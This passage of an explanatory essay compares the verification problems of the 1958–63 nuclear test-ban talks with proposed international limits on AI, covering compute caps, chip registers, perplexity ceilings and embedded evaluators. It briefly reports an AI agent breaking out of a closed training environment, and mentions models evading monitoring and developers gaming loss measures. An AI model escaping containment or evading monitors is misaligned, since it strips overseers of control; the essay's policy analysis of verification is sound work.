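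The calculation covers only whether a surprise attack would succeed. If war broke out anyway, 100 missiles on each side would kill far more people than 20 would. Schelling called his version "much too specialized" to make a strong case for arms races.

### Why underground tests were the hard case

The formal test ban talks opened in Geneva on 31 October 1958. The delegates argued over the agenda for three weeks and then went ahead without one. In January 1959 the United States announced that new underground tests in Nevada indicated that the network in the experts' plan could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than the five the experts had thought.

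A seismologist has to detect a tremor, work out where it came from, and decide whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. In 1958 the only accepted way to tell them apart was to look at the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first rise at every station, whereas in an earthquake it rises at some and falls at others. The first movement is often so small that background noise hides it. A dishonest government could also reverse the reading at most of its stations by switching a few wires, which is why the West would not rely on stations run by the Soviet Union.

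Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then worked out how to hide a test. A bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity might shake the ground 300 times less than it otherwise would. The American physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present this theory to the Soviet delegation, recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it.

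Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would look just like a five-kiloton explosion. According to Richards and Zavales, the true number turned out to be about zero. Seismologists found that earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions of similar size, often five to ten times stronger. Measuring these waves let them tell the two apart, but the method came too late for the negotiators. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted to in 1963.

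Hiding a test was also harder than Latter's theory suggested. In 1962 the United States planned to spend $3.2 million building a cavity for an explosion of only a tenth of a kiloton. Three years later it had spent more than that and had not started digging the cavity.

Still, caution was reasonable at the time. When the United States set off a bomb 350 metres under New Mexico in December 1961, instruments measured its depth as about 130 kilometres. Under rules the Soviet Union had proposed, the explosion would have counted as an earthquake, and nobody could have inspected it. Schelling expected this sort of trouble with any agreement, since somebody can always discover a new way to cheat the year after the experts deal with the last one.

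### Three inspections or eight?

If instruments could not identify the cause of a tremor, a team could visit the site. The two sides bargained for three years over how many visits to allow on Soviet territory each year.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring and summer 1962 | Fewer than before, but no number | None |
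| Winter 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

These talks moved in March 1962 to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from neither. The Soviet delegates now argued that inspectors were unnecessary because each country could detect others' tests from its own territory. The eight neutral countries suggested that an international scientific commission choose which tremors to inspect, but the Western powers refused.

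On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties. The first banned all tests and required inspections, while the second banned all but underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the first because inspectors could spy and the second because it allowed underground tests to continue.

After the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides moved closer. The Soviet Union renewed its offer of two or three inspections. It also offered to accept sealed automatic recorders on its territory, an idea that American and Soviet scientists had worked out at a Pugwash conference. But the talks broke down on 31 January 1963, with the two sides still five or six inspections apart. They also disagreed on the number of recorders, as the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would accept three.

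The difference between three inspections and eight was smaller than it looked, because a country developing a new weapon would usually need several tests. American research suggested that only 10 to 15 large tremors a year in the Soviet Union would remain unexplained. Suppose there are 12, that inspectors choose among them at random, and that they always recognise a test. If only one of the 12 is a secret test, the chance of catching it is 25 per cent with three inspections and 67 per cent with eight. If four are tests, three inspections have about a 75 per cent chance of catching at least one, and eight are almost certain to. Smaller tests would have been harder to catch, because they could be confused with many more tremors.

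Politics made compromise difficult on both sides. Soviet officials saw the inspectors as "NATO spies", as Time put it, and were hiding that their missile force fell far short of their claims. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and preferably more, to approve a treaty. Richards and Zavales doubt that a complete ban had enough support in Congress even if the two governments had agreed on the number of inspections. Edward Teller, the best-known American opponent of a ban, was telling Republican congressmen that the Soviet terms amounted to a moratorium with no police.

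### A treaty without inspectors

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. Kennedy sent Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat, to Moscow to try once more for a complete ban and, if that failed, to settle for a partial one. The only seismologist in the American delegation asked to meet Soviet colleagues but was told they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

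The negotiators finished in ten days, working from the Western draft that the Soviet Union had rejected the year before. The foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August. It has five short articles and no provisions for verification. Each government would watch for the other's tests from outside its territory, by collecting debris and listening for sound waves. An American panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space or inland waters would be hard to detect. Both governments accepted that risk but would not accept a similar risk with underground tests.

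### Why the two sides agreed in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis, the usual explanation for the 1963 treaty, accounts for its timing better than for its terms. The crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Cameron adds that failure in Cuba convinced Khrushchev that confrontation had gone as far as it could. But Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests as early as April 1959, and the Western draft treaty predated the crisis by two months. Fear of war was also not enough by itself to produce a treaty, since the first talks after the crisis failed.

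Public alarm about fallout helps to explain which tests the treaty banned. Radioactivity rose around the world in 1962, and some scientists warned that milk might soon need protective measures. But people had been protesting since the mid-1950s, and the heaviest testing ever still took place between September 1961 and December 1962. Once the leaders wanted an agreement, reducing fallout was a popular goal they could agree on. The concern about fallout may also have weakened support for a complete ban, since contained underground tests did the public no visible harm.

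Neither explanation makes clear why Khrushchev gave up his demand for a halt to underground tests. Cameron, following the historian Marc Trachtenberg, attributes the concession to Soviet leaders' fear that West Germany would build nuclear weapons and use them to challenge the division of Germany. A ban on atmospheric tests would make it much harder for a country without the bomb to develop one, so Moscow valued West Germany's signature. In return, American and Soviet officials reached an unwritten understanding that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

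The evidence for this bargain is indirect, because the two governments kept it implicit, and historians still dispute whether West Germany wanted a bomb. The treaty also did little to stop countries that were determined to get one. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. But West Germany depended on American troops and could hardly refuse. The shared interest in keeping West Germany non-nuclear probably best explains why Moscow thought a partial ban was worth having, even though the Cuban missile crisis made the leaders ready to negotiate.

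### What the treaty changed

The treaty greatly reduced fallout. More than a hundred other countries signed it by the end of 1963, and even France and China eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. China carried out the last such test in 1980.

The treaty did very little to slow the development of weapons. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by all the nuclear powers over the next three decades, or about one a week. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on a large underground programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring, and Kennedy agreed. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's lead, because the United States was better at testing underground. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

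By Schelling and Halperin's standard, the treaty was a modest success at most. It didn't protect either side's missiles from a first strike or save much money. It may have made war less likely by calming the dispute over Germany, but that dispute had little to do with the technical stability Schelling and Halperin had in mind.

### The treaties that followed

The agreements of 1972 were much closer to their ideas. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited nationwide missile defences, so that neither country could hope to block the other's retaliation. The other agreement froze only the number of long-range missile launchers on each side, and both countries went on to put several accurate warheads on each missile. By 1985 Schelling was complaining that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators were counting weapons and ignoring the technology that made a first strike more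 tempting.

The Soviet Union finally accepted on-site inspection in a 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of shorter-range missiles. The Cold War was ending, and large cuts in long-range weapons followed. In 1996 governments completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which they had failed to agree on in 1963. Its seismic networks have 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations, about as many in total as the experts had recommended in 1958. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States, have not done so.

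Most of the limits on weapons have since disappeared. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking the 1987 treaty. The last agreement, New START, had been in force since 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year, nearly twice the number Kennedy had asked for. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

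## Could limits on AI be agreed and checked as limits on nuclear arms were?

New START limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which inspectors could visit and count. Most proposed limits on AI concern things harder to see, such as how much computing went into a model or what it can do.

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, saw verification as a serious obstacle to limiting AI. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), they observed that Cold War constraints emerged where each side could feasibly verify what the other was doing. Nuclear weapons are physical objects, but the main advances in AI happen in people's heads and in laboratories. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development, and the technology moves too fast for talks that take decades.

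They still wanted Biden and Xi to hold a summit on AI arms control. But they dismissed calls to pause or abolish advanced AI, because no great power had ever given up a technology it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The political scientist Robert Trager made the narrower claim, in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, that major powers have never agreed to limit a technology they thought very important for their security unless they had a military substitute. The 1972 treaty on missile defences fits this rule, since the United States and the Soviet Union could both rely on their offensive missiles. It's hard to say what would substitute for superintelligence. But a government that expects to lose control of superintelligence may not want it.

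### What the limits would restrict

| What is limited | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | A ban on training above a set number of calculations | Better methods get more out of the same number |
| Chips | A register of chips, licences for data centres, export controls | The same chips serve ordinary businesses |
| Dangerous abilities | No model that can give real help with biological weapons | Tests can miss an ability |
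| Military uses | Human control of nuclear launches | A rival can't see the software in a command system |
| AI research | A cap on the share of compute that companies spend on it | Auditors need records of nearly all computing |
| Overall capability | A ceiling on a general score | One score leaves a lot out |

Researchers usually measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required reporting of training runs above 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a much stricter draft treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and countries would have to put any group of more than about 16 leading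 chips in a monitored facility.

The other main plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It would slow AI development through an international effort, an approach now known as "pacing the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears. The phrase comes from an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support such an effort. Lifland and colleagues have since also worked on domestic rules, in case these come first and other countries join later.

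Limits on training size have become unreliable. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The 2023 threshold would therefore have missed some of the most capable models. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws relied too heavily on the assumption that scale brings capability. That warning has held up well, though Caputo was wrong that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, might be reaching its limits.

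Limits on a model's abilities address the danger more directly, but a test can check them only while it can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, find that the skills that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) want AI researchers to develop the missing methods for verifying limits on military AI. They accept that it may be too early for treaties and that confidence-building measures are a more realistic start.

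In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare two possible limits on AI research. A cap restricts the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. A lag lets a company use a model for AI research only once it is, say, six months old, so that a new model can't immediately help to build its successor. They slightly prefer the cap, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

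### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

The newest proposal would limit overall capability. It began with *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November 2026. Pachocki released the company's record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and suggested that all developers use this measure to set common limits. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

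Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, took this further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their first principle is that developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second principle is that a developer should have to show it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

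Their reason goes beyond the usual fear that AI will have the wrong goals. They wrote that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same.

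*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post does say that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and lost ground to competitors as a result. No rival could have confirmed that pause from outside. By contrast, anyone with the right instruments could detect a large nuclear test that ended the testing moratorium of 1958.

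### Perplexity in a small calculation

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. A better model gives a higher probability to the token that actually follows.

Suppose a passage has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 50, 25, 80 and 40 per cent. To get the loss, take the natural logarithm of each probability, change the sign and average the results:

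loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 0.92) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.80

perplexity = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2

The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect model would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures its models on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

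| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| 0.69 | 1.99 | 50% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A model with a loss of 0.69 assigns a correct 100-token passage about 1,100 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.76 does.

Negotiators would have little time to agree on a ceiling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate but only five to six months at the new one, whereas the test ban talks took eight years. The acceleration could be partly an artefact, since OpenAI admits its test text is short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity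 As Measure of Intelligence*, considers this possible but doubts it.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 1.00 and 0.77. Anthropic would seem much closer to a common ceiling even though its model predicted the passage no better. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would do it. But each company also tests its models on its own private code, so a fair comparison would need a shared text that no developer had seen.

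### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

The first is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach a model skills such as solving problems and writing code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a ceiling on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A ceiling on loss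 would have missed most of the progress in that period.

Kaplan also thinks developers could very easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate cheating would be easy but thinks most other measures would be even easier to game.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses thousands of simulated tasks, called environments, and the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The 1972 limit on missile launchers had a similar drawback, since it left both sides free to add warheads.

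Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two companies disagree less than they seem to in the exchange. Adding measures closes loopholes but also gives the parties more to argue about. A Chinese developer, for example, would have no particular reason to accept Anthropic's own index.

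Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, raised another weakness of any ceiling on finished models. Researchers can keep finding better methods while staying below it, so capability could jump all at once if someone later breaks the agreement or steals the methods.

### Are chips like uranium?

A government can limit AI without measuring intelligence by limiting chips. Developers need chips, data and algorithms, and the last two are almost impossible to control, but very few companies can make the best chips. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute, told CyberScoop that limiting chips was the best governance available, though not the best imaginable.

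Chips are like uranium and plutonium in some ways. All three are physical, expensive to produce and hard to do without. Every large training run needs chips, just as every route to a bomb began with uranium, which is why the 1946 consultants wanted to control it.

The amount of material needed for a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. The IAEA estimates that a country might make one bomb from eight kilograms of plutonium. The number of chips needed for a given AI ability, however, keeps falling as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the computing needed each year, a limit that was just strict enough today would be eight times too loose in three years.

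Each bomb needs its own plutonium, so inspectors who know how much a country has can estimate how many bombs it could build. But the same chips can train one model after another, and each model can then be copied without limit. Chips also give off no radiation for a detector to find, and most of them are used for ordinary commercial work. Controlling chips would slow a determined state and make its project easier to notice, but an inventory of them doesn't show what models a country has already built.

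### How inspectors could check a limit on training

If two governments agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, checking would begin with the chips. Each government would register every advanced chip as it left the factory and record each sale and transfer. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample of serial numbers. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1,000 were missing, they would have to check about 3,000 to have the same chance. Random checks would not find smuggled chips that were never registered.

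The next step is to look for unregistered data centres. Satellites can photograph large buildings and their cooling equipment, and a big site needs a power supply that is difficult to hide. How well this works depends on the size of the forbidden training run. The table is for a 30-day run on chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second and need 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Those speed and power figures are roughly right for a leading chip of 2023.

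| Size of training run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | About 100,000 | 140 megawatts, enough for over 100,000 American homes |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 10,000 | 14 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts, no more than a hospital might use |

A satellite would probably detect the first of these sites and miss the third. Newer chips need less power for the same work, and a developer willing to wait a year could use a twelfth as many chips. The negotiators of 1958 had the same difficulty detecting small underground nuclear tests. Developers can also divide the work among scattered chips. By 2023 the company Together had trained a model this way over slow internet connections, though it was much smaller than the leading models.

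Observers can find a data centre from outside but can't see what its chips are doing, so inspectors would have to go in. They could check the chips against the register, look at how the machines are connected and install seals or monitoring devices. Training a large model needs fast links among thousands of chips, while much smaller groups of chips can answer customers' questions. Inspectors could therefore limit some kinds of training by restricting the links, at least until developers found training methods that needed fewer fast links.

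The last step is to check the training itself. In a design that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, chips would occasionally save a small record of the model they were working on. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how the run had produced those records. An inspector could take a sample of chips, read their records and repeat short pieces of the training to see whether the results matched. If the developer had secretly trained something else, some chips would hold records that it could not explain.

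### What would have to be ready

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared these problems with the record of three types of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that, with certain preparations, verifying limits on AI that needs thousands of specialised chips would be no harder than the tasks nuclear inspectors had managed.

Baker set two conditions. First, researchers would have to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and these would work only if inspectors had access. Second, governments would need to build an incomplete verification system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

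The IAEA's history supports the second condition. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1990s, the agency gained wider inspection powers through additional agreements with its members. It could do this fairly quickly because it already existed.

Reliable ways to check limits on AI are still some way off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker and several colleagues published through RAND in 2025, is probably the most thorough recent technical study. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features built into chips, separate devices attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone who cheated would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues say that nobody has yet built or stress-tested most of this technology.

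Company records could be ready sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a scheme in which AI companies would regularly disclose how they use their compute, and an independent auditor would check these reports. In an invented example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for research to make AI more capable and 19 per cent to serve customers. An agreement could cap the research share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year, but they think this delay would most likely not be enough to prevent disaster.

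The company would log the chip type, hours used, purpose, model and data for each job on its chips. In the fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic system couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one reporting 15 per cent could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows.

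Somebody also has to decide which work counts toward a limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but they prefer to exempt some safety research and services for customers, and to err on the side of counting too much.

This kind of accounting may be unavoidable. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that unless chips are switched off, almost any restriction on AI research, including a lag, can be evaded by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

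### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have already let in something like inspectors. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The following month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

These evaluators can learn things that satellites can't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they check how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Checking compliance with a treaty on AI research would require much the same information.

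But the companies limit what evaluators can examine and publish. OpenAI's evaluators each work within an agreed scope, and the company can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Anthropic can't veto the reports of its six METR evaluators but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

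Redactions can force readers to trust an assessor's judgement of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them relied on the missing evidence.

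Confidentiality is no reason to dismiss the evaluators, since nuclear inspectors keep secrets too, and some of the information that Washington and Moscow exchanged under their treaties was not public. The bigger difference is that IAEA inspectors act under agreements between governments, while a company invites its evaluators. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require evaluators with employee-like access and a limit on how fast AI improves itself. Even with such a law, Chinese officials would need some reason to believe an American nonprofit. An international team could include Chinese inspectors, but American companies would be far more reluctant to let them in.

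### Copies, algorithms, double uses and secrets

A trained model is a file that can be copied over the internet. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told CyberScoop that one leak is enough to put a model out of anyone's control. Missile treaties never had to deal with this problem, because missiles can't be copied that way. The usual reply is to limit training so that the dangerous model is never made. Controls on chips also restrict what a thief can do with a stolen model, because running many copies of a large model takes a lot of chips. Neither reply helps much if a few copies are enough to cause harm.

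Better algorithms are probably a more serious problem, because they weaken every limit based on chips or training size. An agreement could lower its limits each year, but each reduction would bring the limit closer to a training size that nobody can detect from outside, as the training table shows. MIRI's proposal sets its threshold low enough to still work if algorithms improve somewhat, so it relies heavily on registering chips and inspecting buildings.

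Civilian and military uses of AI are hard to tell apart because they run on the same hardware. A limit on size avoids this problem because it applies regardless of purpose. The 1963 treaty likewise banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including peaceful ones for digging canals. Such a rule blocks useful work along with dangerous work. Limits on particular military uses would cost the economy much less but would be nearly impossible to check.

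The conflict over secrets did the most to defeat earlier nuclear proposals. Inspectors in a data centre might learn how a company trains its models, or what a foreign saboteur would need to know to attack the site. Fujimoto and Benz describe how negotiators handled a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on shorter-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, so nobody had to open a missile.

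AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that inspectors can detect from a nuclear warhead. Studying a model's internal workings does not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. The most promising way to check a limit while keeping models secret is a verification device that could show a training run was smaller than the limit without revealing the model. But both countries would have to trust the device, and a country that makes its own chips might be able to tamper with it.

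### Who would give up more?

Even a limit that inspectors could check perfectly would need governments to agree to it. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could slow down and keep its main advantage over China, which is having about nine times as much compute, and that a few months' lead in research matters less.

Because of that advantage, the form of the limit matters. Suppose the United States has 900,000 chips and China has 100,000. If both cap AI research at 15 per cent of their compute, the United States can use 135,000 chips for research and China 15,000. The cap would slow both countries but preserve the American lead, so China might see it as another Baruch Plan. China would find an equal cap of 15,000 chips each much more attractive, but the United States would have to give up most of the lead that lets it slow down without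 falling behind. A compromise could let China catch up partway, or offer it something else in return.

The governments would also have to know what they were negotiating. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and predicts that policymakers will turn to a flawed version if nobody has developed a better one when they want it. The late-2026 proposals are a start, but most apply to companies in one country. Altman linked OpenAI's proposal to a White House accord in which American developers promised to set common safety standards. Beijing has made no such promise about perplexity or anything like it.

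### What could be checked from outside?

The atmospheric test ban needed no inspectors because debris and sound waves from explosions crossed borders. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on new data centres above a certain size. Each country could use its own satellites to watch for large buildings and power lines. It would also have some warning of a violation, because a large data centre takes many months to build, while a government usually learned of a nuclear test only after the explosion.

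Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, so a ban on new data centres that relied on these images would have to cover both uses. That would be expensive for companies and their users. The ban would also leave existing data centres alone, and these are already large enough to train the models that worry people. Developers would keep improving algorithms there, much as weapons development continued through underground tests after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

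Governments could check a few other limits without entering a laboratory. Anyone can test a public model, so a rival could tell whether a developer had released one with a forbidden ability. Governments could also check limits on chip exports, which leave records in more than one country. But checking a ceiling on perplexity, a cap on AI research or a required delay before using new models would take someone inside the company. Checking limits on models that a developer keeps to itself would too, including the unreleased ones that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI already find hard to control.

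## Who supplied the ideas, and who does so for AI?

Employees of AI companies and a few small nonprofits wrote most of the late-2026 proposals for limiting AI. Most of the early ideas about nuclear arms control also came from outside government, largely from a research institute in California, two universities in Massachusetts and a series of international meetings of scientists. Many of the people involved knew one another, and several went to work for Kennedy in 1961.

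### RAND and the Air Force

RAND started in 1946 under a $10 million contract between the US Army Air Forces and the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948, but the Air Force still paid for most of its work in the 1950s.

The contract covered a broad subject, long-range warfare. RAND's managers could choose many of their own questions and turn down Air Force requests. They hired mathematicians and engineers at first, and soon added economists and political scientists.

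The study of bomber bases shows why this freedom mattered. The Air Force wanted to know how to acquire and build overseas bases cheaply, and a study limited to that question would have been about building costs. Albert Wohlstetter decided it mattered more whether bombers at those bases would survive an attack, and spent more than two years on that problem with two economists and an aeronautical engineer. The team then gave some ninety briefings to officers and officials.

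RAND's researchers also studied history. Roberta Wohlstetter, who was married to Albert, examined why the United States had failed to foresee the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to Zarate and Sokolski, she found that American analysts had plenty of warning signs but couldn't pick them out from a mass of irrelevant information.

Politicians could still object to a topic. In 1958 newspapers reported that RAND had been studying surrender. The study was a history of how the Second World War had ended in several countries, but the Senate voted 88 to 2 to stop the government from paying for research on an American surrender.

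### Seminars, Pugwash and a new agency

Many of the physicists came to arms control by a different route. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of a 1957 government study on defending the country against nuclear attack. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) quotes his later account of how the study convinced him that no amount of effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war, as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match that effort.

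In the summer of 1960, scientists and strategists met near Boston for a study organised by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Schelling and Halperin's book on arms control grew out of it. That autumn Harvard and MIT started a joint faculty seminar on the subject, whose members included Schelling, Wiesner and Henry Kissinger.

The Pugwash meetings brought Soviet scientists into the discussion. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a house and paid for the meeting. Three of them were Soviet and one was Chinese. Participants came as individuals, but the Soviet scientists needed their government's permission to travel and would report back to it. This made them very good messengers, though poor sources of independent Soviet opinion. Wiesner attended the Pugwash meeting in Moscow in late 1960, weeks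 before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

For much of the 1950s the United States put together a new team for each negotiation, with poor results at the 1958 conference on surprise attack. Kennedy complained during his campaign that fewer than a hundred people in the government worked on disarmament. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Its first director, William Foster, had led the American delegation in 1958. The agency paid for research, prepared negotiating positions and employed people who remembered the last round of talks. The State Department absorbed it in 1999.

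| Person | Earlier work | Role in government in the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics at RAND | Pentagon comptroller, who brought in RAND's methods for comparing weapons |
| Alain Enthoven | RAND economist | Head of the Pentagon's systems analysis office |
| Henry Rowen | RAND economist who worked on the bases study | Senior Pentagon official for international security |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist | White House national security staff, and a member of the 1963 test ban delegation |
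| John McNaughton | Harvard law professor | Pentagon lawyer, and a member of the same delegation |

Schelling turned down a Pentagon post and recommended McNaughton. When McNaughton protested that he knew nothing about arms control, Schelling offered to teach him. Albert Wohlstetter never held office either, but in 1965 McNamara gave him the Defense Department's highest honour, which had never before gone to someone outside the Pentagon. Zarate and Sokolski note that people Wohlstetter and his wife had taught served in every administration from Kennedy's to George W. Bush's.

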